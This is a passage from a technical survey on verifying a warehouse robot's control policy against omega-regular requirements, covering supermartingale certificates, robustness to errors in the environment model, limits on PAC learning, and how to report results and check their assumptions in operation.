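But the gambler's expected time to fall into debt is infinite, because some lucky streaks last extremely long. In the Streett pair for this problem, A is the set of solvent states and B is empty. A Streett supermartingale V would therefore bound the expected number of solvent steps by V(x)/ε, which is impossible if V is finite. According to Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, every earlier omega-regular certificate that assigns a single number to each state, including those from 2025, fails here for the same reason. In their paper on value functions, Abate and colleagues cite a 2025 proof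 by Satoshi Kura and Hiroshi Unno that a Streett supermartingale exists exactly when the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite.

This limitation is often harmless in practice, because in a finite chain, if the run is certain to reach a set of states from everywhere, the expected time to reach it is finite. The limitation matters mainly for unbounded quantities, such as the length of a queue in which orders arrive exactly as fast as the robot delivers them. A robot whose average wait between deliveries is infinite would be of little use, even if it satisfied GF dock with probability 1.

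### Splitting a requirement into absorbing regions

Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy closed the gap in May 2026 by splitting every reactivity property, and thus every omega-regular one, into simpler proofs. The analyst chooses a region I for the whole requirement and, for each pair (A, B), an absorbing region J that lies inside I and outside A. Two conditions must hold for each pair:

- From every state in J, the probability of ever returning to A is at most some fixed number below 1.
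- From every state in I, the run later reaches B, reaches J or leaves I, with probability 1.

The requirement then holds with at least the probability that the run never leaves I.

The name "absorbing region" is slightly misleading, because a run may leave J and even return to A, though with probability 1 it returns only finitely many times. If each return has probability at most 0.82, the probability of n returns is at most 0.82ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. A run that stays in I reaches B or J infinitely often. If it reaches B infinitely often, it satisfies the pair. Otherwise it reaches J infinitely often and, with probability 1, eventually stops returning to A, which also satisfies the pair.

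In the casino, J is debt and I contains every state. The proof needs a function or two for each part:

| What to prove | Conditions on the functions | Functions for the casino |
|---|---|---|
| From debt, the gambler may never become solvent again | At least 1 on A, below 1 by a fixed margin on J, no average rise outside A | 1 when solvent, (9/11)ʷ at a debt of w dollars |
| The gambler falls into debt with probability 1 | One function is 0 on B and J and does not rise on average before that; a whole-number rank has a minimum probability of dropping at each step | Both are wealth plus 1 when solvent, 0 in debt |
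| The run stays in I | At least 1 outside I, no average rise inside it; its starting value bounds the probability of leaving | 0 everywhere |

The second row is the main difference from the earlier certificates. With a fair coin, the gambler's wealth stays the same on average, so it cannot be used where a function must fall by ε. Here the wealth only has to avoid rising on average, and the rank drops with probability 0.5 at each toss. The minimum probability of a drop may depend on the size of the first function, as long as the rank is bounded wherever the first function is bounded. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues took this rule for proving that a run reaches a target, along with one other, from earlier work on whether random programs terminate.

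### Where completeness holds

The split itself is complete for all state spaces, including continuous ones. If a Markov chain satisfies the requirement with probability 1, suitable regions exist for which the run stays in I with probability 1. If the probability is p < 1, then for every positive ε there are suitable regions for which the run stays in I with probability at least p − ε.

A variation on the casino shows why this small gap is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the gambler starts with a debt of 5 dollars and goes home for good once it is paid off. The probability of ever going home is (9/11)⁵, or 0.36665. If I includes debts of every size, the second condition fails, because the debt may grow for ever without the run leaving I. If I includes only debts below 20 dollars, the bound is 0.355, since it leaves out gamblers whose debt reaches 20 dollars but who still recover. A limit of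 50 dollars raises the bound to 0.36662. Higher limits bring the bound closer to the true probability, but no finite limit makes the two equal.

The certificates are complete in a narrower sense, because completeness requires each function in the table to exist whenever the statement it proves is true. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues establish this for countably infinite state spaces, such as the integers, where the certificates are complete for requirements that hold with probability 1 and complete up to ε for the others. For continuous states, a complete rule for proving that a run reaches a target with probability 1 is missing. An analyst whose robot has continuous states can still use the split, but has to prove that part with a rule that may fail even when the statement is true. The completeness result also assumes a fixed policy and transition probabilities that don't change over time.

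The certificate's completeness does not give us an algorithm for finding it. The existence proof defines I as the set of states from which the probability of meeting the requirement is above some threshold, and J as the states in I, outside A, from which the run returns to A with probability at most 0.5. An analyst who already knew these probabilities would have little need for the certificate. No algorithm can find a certificate in every case where one exists. An ordinary computer program is a special case of a Markov chain, and "the program never halts" is an omega-regular property. If an algorithm always found a certificate for programs that never halt, we could solve the halting problem by running it alongside any program until either it found a certificate or the program halted.

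An algorithm can still work for many practical cases. Kura and Unno had already given complete rules for these properties in 2025, but their certificates may assign a probability distribution to each state, which makes the rules hard to automate. The new certificates use ordinary numbers, so existing search methods might be adapted to find them. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues leave this to future work.

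### When a value function is already a certificate

As mentioned in the section on certificates, a constant minus the policy's value function can be a certificate. The value function gives the expected future reward from each state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and colleagues work out which rewards make this difference a Streett supermartingale.

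For a requirement like GF dock, the reward is 1 at every step at the dock and 0 elsewhere. The value can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, and the certificate is 100 minus the value. Each step before the next visit brings the reward closer, so the value rises on average and the certificate falls. If the expected time to reach the dock is at most H steps from everywhere in I, the average fall is at least

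(1 − γ) · γᴴ⁻¹.

For H = 50 this is 0.006, but for H = 1,000 it is 0.0000004. A trained network that estimates values of up to 100 would have to be extremely precise for a verifier to confirm such a small fall. A γ closer to 1 helps with long waits but also makes the values larger.

For other Streett pairs, the same reward design also has to reward states from which the run never visits A or B again. These depend on the policy and are usually hard to compute. A second design avoids this by giving a reward in B and a penalty in A outside B, and by discounting only the steps spent in A or B. The reward must be large enough relative to the penalty, with a ratio of at least

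(1/(1 − γ)) · (1/γᴴ⁺¹ − 1),

where H now limits the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B. With γ = 0.99, the ratio is 8.4 for H = 7, which the paper's example meets with a ratio of 10. It rises to 67 for H = 50 and to 2.3 million for H = 1,000.

The experiments used a slippery maze of 20 by 20 cells, where the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight specifications, Abate and colleagues took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. They computed the value functions exactly, then checked the certificate's conditions in every reachable state. All eight satisfying policies passed and all eight others failed, in agreement with the model checker PRISM. The failing policies met their specifications with probabilities between 2% and 83%, but the method cannot distinguish between them because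 it gives no bound on these probabilities.

These tests confirm the theorems but don't verify anything that PRISM couldn't, since the product of maze and automaton has at most 2,800 states. The approach could be more useful for continuous models, for which Abate and colleagues found no existing method that learns omega-regular certificates from data. A learned value function that passed the check in every state of I would be sufficient proof, even if it was inaccurate and nobody had established H. If it failed, the analyst wouldn't know whether the policy or the approximation had caused the failure.

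### Endless deliveries and recharging

Suppose the warehouse robot must keep delivering if orders keep coming, recharge whenever its battery is low, and never enter the people zone. The region I contains the states of the main floor where the robot is outside the zone and its battery isn't flat. The first two requirements each give a Streett pair.

| | Deliveries | Recharging |
|---|---|---|
| A | Steps at which an order arrives | All states |
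| B | The robot is at the dock | The automaton is in *clear* |
| J | The warehouse has closed, and reopens with probability at most 0.3 | Empty, because J must lie outside A |
| What the run must reach from every state in I, unless it leaves I | The dock or a closed warehouse | *Clear* |

Subtask bounds can prove the last row, but only if they cover the robot's failures. A success bound of 0.99 for Deliver doesn't specify where the robot ends up when Deliver fails. The analyst therefore has to add a recovery subtask whose entry region includes every state in which a failed attempt can end. The recovery subtask's success bound can be low. Suppose that from every state in I, the robot has a probability of at least 0.5 of reaching the dock or leaving I within 600 steps. The probability that it has done neither after n such periods is at most 0.5ⁿ. The robot therefore eventually does one or the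 other with probability 1, in at most 1,200 steps on average.

The remaining task is to bound the probability of leaving I. Entering the people zone violates the requirement permanently, so no recovery subtask can help. If a fence makes entry impossible in the model, the possibility of entry doesn't reduce the bound. If each delivery carries a one-in-a-million risk of entry, the probability of avoiding the zone forever is 0, and the analyst should instead report the probability of avoiding it over a finite horizon, such as 0.905 for 100,000 deliveries. Establishing such a small risk by trials alone would take about 3 million deliveries without a failure.

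A flat battery raises a different problem. Suppose each attempt to connect to the charger works with probability 0.9, and a low battery lasts for ten attempts. The robot runs out of power with probability 10⁻¹⁰ per recharge. With five recharges a day, the probability that this happens within ten years is about 2 in a million. Over an infinite horizon it happens with probability 1, so the probability of obeying the recharging rule forever is 0.

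The analyst can report the ten-year figure, or extend the model to include staff who carry a robot with a flat battery to the charger. In the extended model, a flat battery is a recoverable failure, and I can include it. As far as the battery is concerned, the robot then obeys the recharging rule for ever with probability 1, provided someone always fetches it.

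## Allowing for errors in the environment model over long horizons

The results for endless requirements depend on which transition probabilities are exactly 0, and nobody knows a real warehouse that precisely. Wheels may slip more often than in the model, or people may use an aisle that is empty in the model. The analyst therefore has to work out how far the real satisfaction probability can be below the computed one.

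We measure model error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. Let ε be the largest distance between the model's next-state distribution and the real one, over all states and all actions the policy can choose there. The error is still at most ε when the policy randomises, because the policy mixes the model's distributions and the real ones in the same proportions.

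### How one-step errors add up

Coupling compares a robot in the model with one in the real warehouse by drawing their random moves together. Both robots have the same policy and starting state. Suppose a wheel slips with probability 0.010 in the model and 0.011 in reality. We draw one number uniformly between 0 and 1 for both robots. The model robot slips if the number is below 0.010, and the real robot slips if it is below 0.011. Each robot slips with the correct probability, but they behave differently only if the number falls between 0.010 and 0.011, which has probability 0.001.

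In general, two robots in the same state can move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. After H steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. If a property depends only on the first H steps, one robot can satisfy it and the other violate it only if they have separated. The two satisfaction probabilities therefore differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^H,

which is never more than Hε.

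| Steps | Largest change for ε = 0.001 | Largest change for ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.095 |

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that this bound also holds for chains with continuous states and that it is tight. For example, suppose the robot never leaves its aisle in the model, but in reality enters the people zone with probability ε at each step. The probabilities of staying out of the zone for H steps then differ by exactly the bound.

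For the warehouse robot, a delivery without recharging takes up to 350 steps and has a bound of 0.980. If ε is 0.001, the analyst has to subtract 0.295, which leaves 0.685. With recharging, the delivery takes up to 850 steps and the bound falls from 0.970 to 0.397. To subtract no more than 0.01 over 850 steps, ε would have to be about 0.000012. Correcting the bounds for Fetch and Deliver separately and then multiplying them barely helps, giving 0.688 instead of 0.685.

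Showing that ε is this small takes a lot of data. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use Hoeffding's inequality to show that ln(2/δ)/(2α²) samples are enough to estimate a transition probability to within α, with an error probability of at most δ. Suppose the robot can move from its present state to only four cells. If each of the four probabilities is within 0.0005 of its true value, the total variation distance is at most 0.001. If the analyst allows a 5% chance of error and divides it equally among the four estimates, the bound requires about 10 million samples from this one state.

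Short tests are also unlikely to reveal such an error. Suppose an observer sees one run, equally likely to come from the model or the real warehouse, and has to guess which. Bian and Abate prove that the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + d/2, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of runs. For runs of 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, d is at most 0.095, so the observer guesses right at most 55% of the time. But the same ε can reduce a guarantee for 1,000 steps by 0.63.

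The comparison needs more care if the model treats slightly different states as equivalent. Suppose the floor has 1,001 patches, numbered from 0 to 1,000, and the robot gets a grip on patch i with probability i/1,000. Neighbouring patches differ by only 0.001, so an engineer might declare them equivalent. Because equivalence is transitive, this makes all the patches equivalent, and any group closed under the equivalence that contains one patch contains them all. If the model sends the robot to patch 0 and the real robot goes to patch 1,000, a check that compares only such groups finds no difference. One step later, the robot has a grip with probability 0 in the model and 1 in reality.

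Bian and Abate point out that, under this kind of definition, the error can reach 1 in two steps for any ε above 0. Their own definition prevents this by requiring every possible move in one system to match a move to an equivalent state in the other, with a total shortfall of at most ε.

### Counting only the steps that the task takes

The bound for H steps is often pessimistic, because it charges for every step up to the deadline. A reach-avoid task ends when the robot reaches the dock or the zone, and errors after that point don't matter. The two robots can separate at step i only if the task is still running then. The probability of separating at that step is therefore at most ε times the probability that the task in the model lasts at least i steps. Adding these up over all steps shows that the success probability changes by at most

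ε × (expected number of steps in the model).

This bound requires no deadline. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem and shows that an earlier bound on the change in the probability of ever reaching a target is tight.

In the walk from the section on certificates, where the robot starts 5 cells from the dock, the task takes 12.5 steps on average. With an ε of 0.001, the real success probability is therefore at most 0.0125 below the model's 0.9998, so it is at least 0.987. The earlier formula, with a deadline of 100 steps, would have bounded the difference at 0.095.

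If the average duration is unknown, a reach-avoid certificate gives an upper bound of 1/d steps, where d is the smallest average decrease in V per step. For the walk with b = 1.5, the bound is 61 steps, almost five times the true value. Like the success bound, the bound on average duration must hold from every entry state.

For a requirement that has no end, the expected number of steps is infinite, and the formula gives no guarantee.

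### Why endless requirements are different

A better formula would not solve this problem. As the previous section showed, a robot that moves from a safe state to a bad one with probability p per step will eventually do so unless p is exactly 0. The probability of satisfying "never bad" is 1 if p = 0 and 0 for any p > 0, so no bound on the model error except ε = 0 limits how much that probability can change.

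Alur and colleagues use the same jump to show that a small model error can also lead to the wrong choice of policy. They construct an environment in which some policy stays safe for ever with probability 1. For every δ above 0, they can change the transition probabilities by at most δ so that every optimal policy for the changed environment has probability 0 of staying safe for ever in the original one. Optimising a policy on a nearly perfect model can therefore give the worst possible result.

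More data can't close the gap. If the testers observe N steps without a leak, they can conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N, or 0.000003 after a million steps. But p could still be 0, in which case the requirement holds over an unlimited horizon with probability 1, or positive, in which case it holds with probability 0. The only valid lower bound on the probability that it holds is therefore 0. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, the same million observations give a lower bound of 0.97.

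The jump goes the other way for F grasp, where the robot keeps trying to pick up a parcel and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The probability that it eventually succeeds is 1 if p is positive and 0 if p is 0. A single success shows that p is positive, though no number of failures can show that it is 0. But data can't establish that the robot will always succeed again either, because that also requires that it can never break its gripper.

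### The impossibility theorems

Yang and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about learning. They proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, which means that a fixed number of steps always decides whether it is satisfied. In their setting, an algorithm can sample the next state for any state and action, and it returns a policy after N samples. The formula is PAC-learnable if some algorithm can guarantee, in every environment, that with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within a chosen error ε of the best possible. N may depend only on the formula, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and it must grow at most polynomially in all of these except the formula.

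The proof uses two environments that look the same until a rare event occurs. Both start in a state g, where the agent chooses action a₁ or a₂. Either action leaves the agent in g with probability 1 − p. In the first environment, with probability p, a₁ leads to the goal h and a₂ leads to a dead end q. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent has to satisfy F h.

Under any policy, the agent leaves g at the same rate in both environments. Whenever an action would take the agent to h in one environment, the same action would take it to q in the other. The policy's success probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so they can't both be above ½. If the algorithm has never seen the agent leave g, it has no information about which environment it is in, so in at least one of them its policy is bad with probability at least ½.

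The probability that N samples contain no departure from g is at least (1 − p)^N. In one of the environments the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. To keep this below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is 0.000001. The algorithm must choose N without knowing p, and for any N there is a p small enough to make it fail.

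To extend the result to other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a repeating run whose outcome can still be reversed after any number of repetitions. For G ¬zone, the run satisfies the formula by circling in a safe aisle, but it could still enter the zone after any lap. For F dock, the run circles without reaching the dock. The proof places the repeating part at g and chooses the labels so that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches h. Every non-finitary formula has such a repeating run. For finitary formulas, the problem reduces to maximising a reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms exist.

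In 2021, Yang and colleagues tested 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in the two-action environment, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy nine times out of ten rose steeply. The experiments illustrate the theorem, but its proof doesn't depend on them and also applies to algorithms not yet invented.

At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved a narrower theorem, that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. They found one safety requirement on which every algorithm fails, whereas Yang and colleagues prove the impossibility separately for each formula that isn't finitary. Alur and colleagues also use a different definition of PAC, in which the algorithm returns a new policy after every step and must, with high probability, return at most N bad ones over an infinite run.

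The proof again uses two environments in which the agent can stay where it is or switch to another state. In the first, staying is perfectly safe and the other state leaks. In the second it is the other way round, so no policy is good in both. Suppose an algorithm may return at most N bad policies. The leak can be so small that, with probability at least 0.9, the algorithm encounters no leak while returning its first 2N + 1 policies, and so behaves the same in both environments. If at most N of these policies were bad in the first environment and at most N in the second, at least one would be good in both, which is impossible.

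### What carries over to checking a fixed policy

The theorems don't apply directly to verification, which doesn't have to find a good policy, but a similar argument limits what testers can conclude about a fixed policy. Suppose a test returns a lower bound on the probability of never entering the zone, and the bound must be correct with 95% confidence in every environment. If each step has a tiny leak probability p, the true probability is 0, so the test may return a positive bound at most 5% of the time. As p shrinks, the test's N samples become indistinguishable from those of a robot with no leak. The test must therefore return 0 at least 95% of the time for that robot too.

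A fixed policy does make one class of requirements easier. F dock isn't PAC-learnable, but a lower bound from trials with a time limit holds for it too. The bound may be far too low if the robot often needs longer, but it is not trivial. What trials can establish depends on the class of the formula:

| Requirement | Lower bound above 0 | Upper bound below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver within 200 steps (finitary) | Yes | Yes |
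| F dock (guarantee) | Yes, by counting early deliveries | No, because a late delivery always remains possible |
| G ¬zone (safety) | No | Yes, by counting early violations |
| GF dock (recurrence) | No | No |

A proof from a known model can fill the gaps in this table, but the guarantee then depends on which transitions the model gives probability zero. An engineer who reports that a real robot satisfies GF dock with probability 1 is assuming that certain events are impossible, even if the report doesn't state that assumption.

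### What extra knowledge costs

The theorems require an algorithm to work in every environment of a given size. Knowing more about the environment can make a guarantee possible again, provided this knowledge does not come from the samples.

One option is to use a known lower bound on the probability of any possible transition, say 0.001. If testers then sample the same state and action 2,995 times without seeing a leak, they can rule out a leak there with 95% confidence, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just below 0.05. Ruling it out means p is exactly 0, so the guarantee holds for every horizon. If the policy visits 10,000 states, keeping 95% confidence across all of them limits each state to a ten-thousandth of the 5% error probability. This takes about 12,200 samples per state, or 122 million in total.

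A simulator's source code can justify such an assumption, since it shows which random choices the program makes. A real warehouse has no known smallest probability. A ladder might fall across the aisle once in ten years, and the robot's logs can't rule out even rarer events. If the assumed minimum is 0.001 but there is a leak of 0.0001, the 2,995 samples miss it 74% of the time, and the test then certifies a robot that will eventually fail with probability 1.

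Alternatively, the analyst may know the transition graph, which specifies which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. In a finite model, the graph alone determines whether a fixed policy meets an LTL requirement with probability 1. If every group of states that the robot can settle in contains the dock, GF dock holds with probability 1 for all positive transition probabilities, so the analyst needs no samples to estimate them. Locked doors and fences can support the claim that certain transitions are impossible.

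The graph isn't enough to determine success probabilities below 1. Suppose that at each step, a robot waiting at a junction leaves for the dock with probability p, leaves for a dead end with probability r, and otherwise stays. Its success probability is p/(p + r). The testers learn about this ratio only when the robot leaves, so the number of samples they need again depends on how rare departures are. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu, 2014) assumes a known graph, and its guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state.

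Perez and colleagues replace both kinds of knowledge with a single number, the ε-recurrence time T. Here ε is the error allowed in the result, not the error in the model. T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run visits at least twice every state in some group that it can never leave. By then the run has usually shown its long-term behaviour.

For a fixed policy, this leads to a test. The testers record runs of length T and graph the transitions in each. They count a run as a success if the group of states it ends up in meets the requirement. This misclassifies at most a share ε of runs, and sampling adds a further error. With ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, the share of successes is within 2ε of the true satisfaction probability with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that means 18,445 runs and an estimate within 0.02.

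The test can give the wrong answer if the analyst underestimates T. Suppose the patrolling robot falls off the platform with probability one in a million per step. The only group it can't leave is then the fallen state, and T is about 3 million steps for ε = 0.05. An analyst who assumes that 10,000 steps are enough will see the robot still circling in 99% of the runs and conclude that it almost always patrols forever.

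Perez and colleagues also show how to derive a limit on T from the smallest transition probability p_min and the number of states |S|:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

This limit can be very large. One of the test environments has 12 states once combined with the automaton, and T is 19 for ε = 0.05. With a smallest probability of 0.2, the formula gives a limit of about 22 billion.

Their learning algorithm, ω-PAC, estimates the transition probabilities by visiting each combination of state and action k times. Until a combination has been visited k times, the algorithm treats it as if it led to certain success, which encourages the agent to explore it. In the 12-state environment, the theorem requires a k of about 71 million to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best with probability at least 0.9. The computation took about 40 minutes in 2023, and every policy they observed was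 optimal. Perez and colleagues conclude that the theoretical k may be much larger than necessary, but the guarantee would not cover a smaller one.

Discounting avoids the need for such knowledge by changing the property being verified. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance that the run stops after each step, so the average run lasts 100 steps. By the argument about expected duration, a model error of 0.001 changes a discounted score between 0 and 1 by at most about 0.1. However, rare disasters barely affect the score. A robot that enters the zone with probability 0.0001 per step has a 0.99 chance of staying out until the run stops, but if the run never stopped, it would eventually enter the zone with probability 1.

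A discount factor closer to 1 makes the score match the original requirement more closely. Alur and colleagues cite methods for which a large enough factor guarantees that the best policy for the discounted score is also the best for the LTL formula. But how large it has to be depends on the transition probabilities, which are unknown, so we can't be sure that a given factor is large enough.

A fixed horizon is usually the most transparent option. If the agent must stay out of the zone for H steps with probability at least 0.99, the leak probability per step must be below about 0.01/H. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300H steps without a leak, about as much testing as 299 trials of H steps each. A horizon of 100,000 steps therefore needs about 30 million steps of data.

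Recent work has not removed the need for such choices. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that existing PAC guarantees depend on parameters that are typically unknown, and instead offers an algorithm whose policies approach the optimum as the number of samples grows without limit. It covers requirements to reach a target, and points out that any algorithm for these also yields one for LTL. For verification, a guarantee in the limit has little value on its own, because it doesn't establish how good the policy is after any given number of samples.

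*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies environments with no maximal end components, which are the largest groups of states where an agent can choose to stay for ever. This restriction alone would not restore a PAC guarantee, since the state g in the two-environment proof isn't an end component either. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) claims the first near-optimal sample counts for its class of recurrence problems, given a simulator that can sample from any state. It leaves omega-regular requirements for future work.

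### Building a margin into the certificate

For some requirements, a certificate can absorb the model error at every step, so that the error doesn't add up over the horizon. Suppose the certificate V takes values between 0 and M, and its expected next value in the model is lower than its present value by at least d. Moving a probability of ε from one next state to another can raise the expected next value by at most εM. In the real environment, V therefore still falls by at least

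d − εM

per step on average. If d is larger than εM, V is a valid certificate for the real environment too, and its conclusion holds over every horizon.

A reach-avoid certificate can always have M = λ, the value it must reach in the unsafe region. Wherever V exceeds λ, the analyst can lower it to λ without breaking any of the four conditions. The tolerated error is then d/λ, so certifying a higher probability, which requires a larger λ, leaves less room for error. The table gives the numbers for the walk, where V(x) = b^(x − 5). The last column applies if the real robot, like the modelled one, can only move to a neighbouring cell.

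| b | Certified success probability | Largest error of any kind | Largest error between neighbouring cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.838 | 0.0044 | 0.155 |
| 1.5 | 0.983 | 0.00029 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.9990 | 0.000003 | 0.033 |
| 2.3 | 0.99976 | 0.00000005 | 0.003 |

The certificate that gives the best bound in the model is also the most sensitive to errors in the model. With b = 2.3, V hardly falls on average, so a small error is enough to make it rise.

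The last two columns differ because they allow different kinds of error. The third column includes errors that put the robot straight into the people zone, where V is highest. If the robot can move at most one cell at a time, V can rise by at most a factor of b, and much larger errors are harmless. Knowing what kind of error is possible can therefore help more than a better estimate of its size. Setting the upper probability limits for impossible transitions to 0 builds the same knowledge into an interval MDP.

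We can also design V for a particular error. Let h(x) be the model's probability of reaching the zone before the dock from x, and t(x) the expected number of steps until the robot reaches either. On average, h stays the same at each step and t falls by 1. The function

V(x) = λ · (h(x) + 0.00101 · t(x))

therefore falls by 0.00101λ per step, which is just enough for an error of 0.001. At the start, h is 0.0002 and t is 12.5, so V is at most 1 if λ is 78. This certifies a success probability of 0.987, the same as the argument about expected duration. In this case the margin pays for the error in advance, for as many steps as the task is expected to take.

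A barrier function, which only shows that the robot stays out of the unsafe region, has no such margin because V doesn't have to fall. A model error can make V rise by up to ελ per step. By the bound for rising barrier functions, the failure probability over T steps is at most 1/λ + εT, so the allowance for model error, εT, again grows with the horizon.

A certificate for a requirement that repeats forever can leave a margin for model error, because V only has to fall between one visit and the next. In the certificate for the recharging rule, V was at most 51 and fell by at least 0.4 per step while the robot needed to visit the charger. The certificate therefore tolerates any error below 0.4/51, or about 0.0078. With an error of 0.001, V still falls by 0.349 per step, and with probability 1 the robot returns to the charger every time it has to. The limit on its average wait rises only from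 128 to 146 steps. Under the first table in this section, the same error would leave no useful guarantee after 10,000 steps.

### Why the theorem still holds

A guarantee for infinitely many steps from an imperfect model requires the error limit to hold in every state, including those that the robot reaches only because the model is wrong. This requirement explains why the guarantee is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which it seems to contradict.

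Suppose the real robot can break down permanently with probability 0.0001 per step. In the states where it still works, this is well within the allowed error of 0.001. But once it has broken down, it stays where it is, whereas in the recharging model it moves closer to the charger with probability 0.7. The model error in that state is therefore at least 0.7, which violates the assumption that the error is at most 0.001 everywhere. If the analyst adds the broken-down state to the model correctly, V can't fall there, so the certificate no longer exists. The margin therefore covers only errors from which the robot recovers, because permanent failures violate the assumption about ε.

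The two environments in the proof show the same limit. If the first is the model and the policy always picks a₁, the agent moves from g to the goal with probability p and otherwise stays in g. Since V is at most 1 in g and at least 0 in the goal, it falls by at most p per step on average. In the second environment, a₁ leads to the dead end with probability p, so the model error in g is exactly p. To tolerate this error, V would have to fall by more than pλ, which is greater than p because λ is above 1. So no certificate for the first environment can have a margin large enough to cover the second.

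To use a certificate here, the analyst would first have to show that the model error in g is smaller than p. Without evidence of this from another source, the analyst has to sample until the agent leaves g, which takes 1/p samples on average.

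## Reporting the result and monitoring its assumptions in operation

The bounds in the previous sections depend on assumptions about the environment, the sensors and the software. An operator who receives only the final bound can't tell when one of these assumptions has failed. The analyst should report the assumptions with the bound, and the operator should check them while the robot works.

### A form for the result

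All the entries in this example are invented.

| Line | Entry for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Specification | Fetch a parcel, then deliver it, and stay out of the people zone until the delivery: ¬zone U (shelf ∧ (¬zone U dock)) |
| Policy version | Four networks and the rule that switches between them, release 3.2, with a fingerprint of each file |
| Environment model | Floor plan of 2 March, a formula for the robot's motion, and a 0.001 probability of wheel slip per half-second step |
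| Starting states | At the charger, no parcel, battery at 90% or more |
| Horizon | One delivery of at most 850 steps |
| Probability | At least 0.970 in the model and 0.950 in the warehouse |
| Confidence | 99%, from the estimate of the slip rate |
| Assumptions | The slip rate is the only difference between model and warehouse; slips are independent; position, battery level and labels are correct; the policy has not changed |
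| Proved by machine | The certificate conditions in every grid cell; every exit region lies inside the next entry region; a delivery in the model lasts at most 200 steps on average |
| Trusted | The translation of the requirement into LTL, the checker's code, and the theorems that turn certificates into a bound for the whole task |

The 0.970 is the product of three subtask bounds of 0.99 each. The robot's logs contain 1,000 slips in a million steps, so the real slip rate is within 0.0001 of the model's with more than 99% confidence. A run takes 200 steps on average, so this error lowers the success probability by at most 0.02, which leaves a lower bound of 0.950.

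If the analyst leaves out the horizon, a manager who reads "0.95" may assume that it covers a day's work, but for 60 deliveries the guarantee is only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05. Even this figure requires the robot to start each delivery at the charger with a nearly full battery. The lines for the specification and the starting states show that the guarantee doesn't cover the trip back from the dock, so the robot could enter the people zone on that trip without violating the specification.

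The last line matters because theorems can contain mistakes too. The printed proof of the tighter certificate bound, for example, contained an error that no check of grid cells could have revealed.

### Assumptions that fail easily

The certificates require the disturbance at each step to be independent of earlier ones. Suppose three slips in a row would carry the robot into the zone. If slips are independent, the probability that three in a row start at a given step is 0.001³, or one in a billion. On an oily floor, one slip might lead to another half the time. The overall slip rate could still be 0.001, but the probability of three in a row would be 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00025, which is 250,000 times as high. The analyst can check for this by counting consecutive slips in the logs. Of 1,000 slips in a million steps, about one should directly follow another if slips are independent, but about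 500 would on the oily floor. If slips turn out to be dependent, the analyst has to add "has just slipped" to the state and repeat the proof.

Labels can also be wrong in operation, because a perception network has to infer them from camera images, whereas the model gives the correct labels for every state. Suppose the network wrongly reports "shelf" with probability 0.0001 per step. In a fetch of 200 steps, the robot then sets off for the dock too early about 2% of the time. Waiting for ten matching images in a row may not help much, because a stack of boxes that looks like the shelf in one image will probably look like it in the next. If the network fails to recognise the people zone, a monitor that uses the same network will not record the violation. A separate sensor, such as a light barrier at the edge of the zone, avoids this problem.

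The checker itself can produce a wrong number. Suppose that at each step a waiting robot enters the zone with probability 10⁻⁷, reaches the dock with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise keeps waiting, so it eventually enters the zone with probability 0.5. A program that starts its estimate at 0 and stops once a round changes it by less than 10⁻⁶ will stop after one round and report a failure probability of 10⁻⁷. A sound program computes both a lower and an upper bound, allows for rounding error, and stops only when the bounds are close together.

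Finally, a policy can change without anyone retraining it. An engineer may round the network's weights to make it run faster, or fit a new camera that changes the network's inputs. Checking the network file's fingerprint against the form at every start-up would catch the rounded weights but not the new camera.

### When the policy cannot observe the full state

Most of the proofs so far assume that the policy receives the full state, but a real robot receives sensor readings, and different states can produce the same reading. Suppose two aisles look identical, but the robot has to turn left in one and right in the other to reach the dock. A wrong turn leads into the zone. If the robot is equally likely to be in either aisle, a policy that uses only the current image succeeds half the time, while one that remembers which junction it passed can succeed every time. The standard model for such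 problems is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds the probability of each observation in each state.

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that planning under these conditions is undecidable if the horizon is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The result also covers avoiding certain states and, when rewards are not discounted, finding approximate answers.

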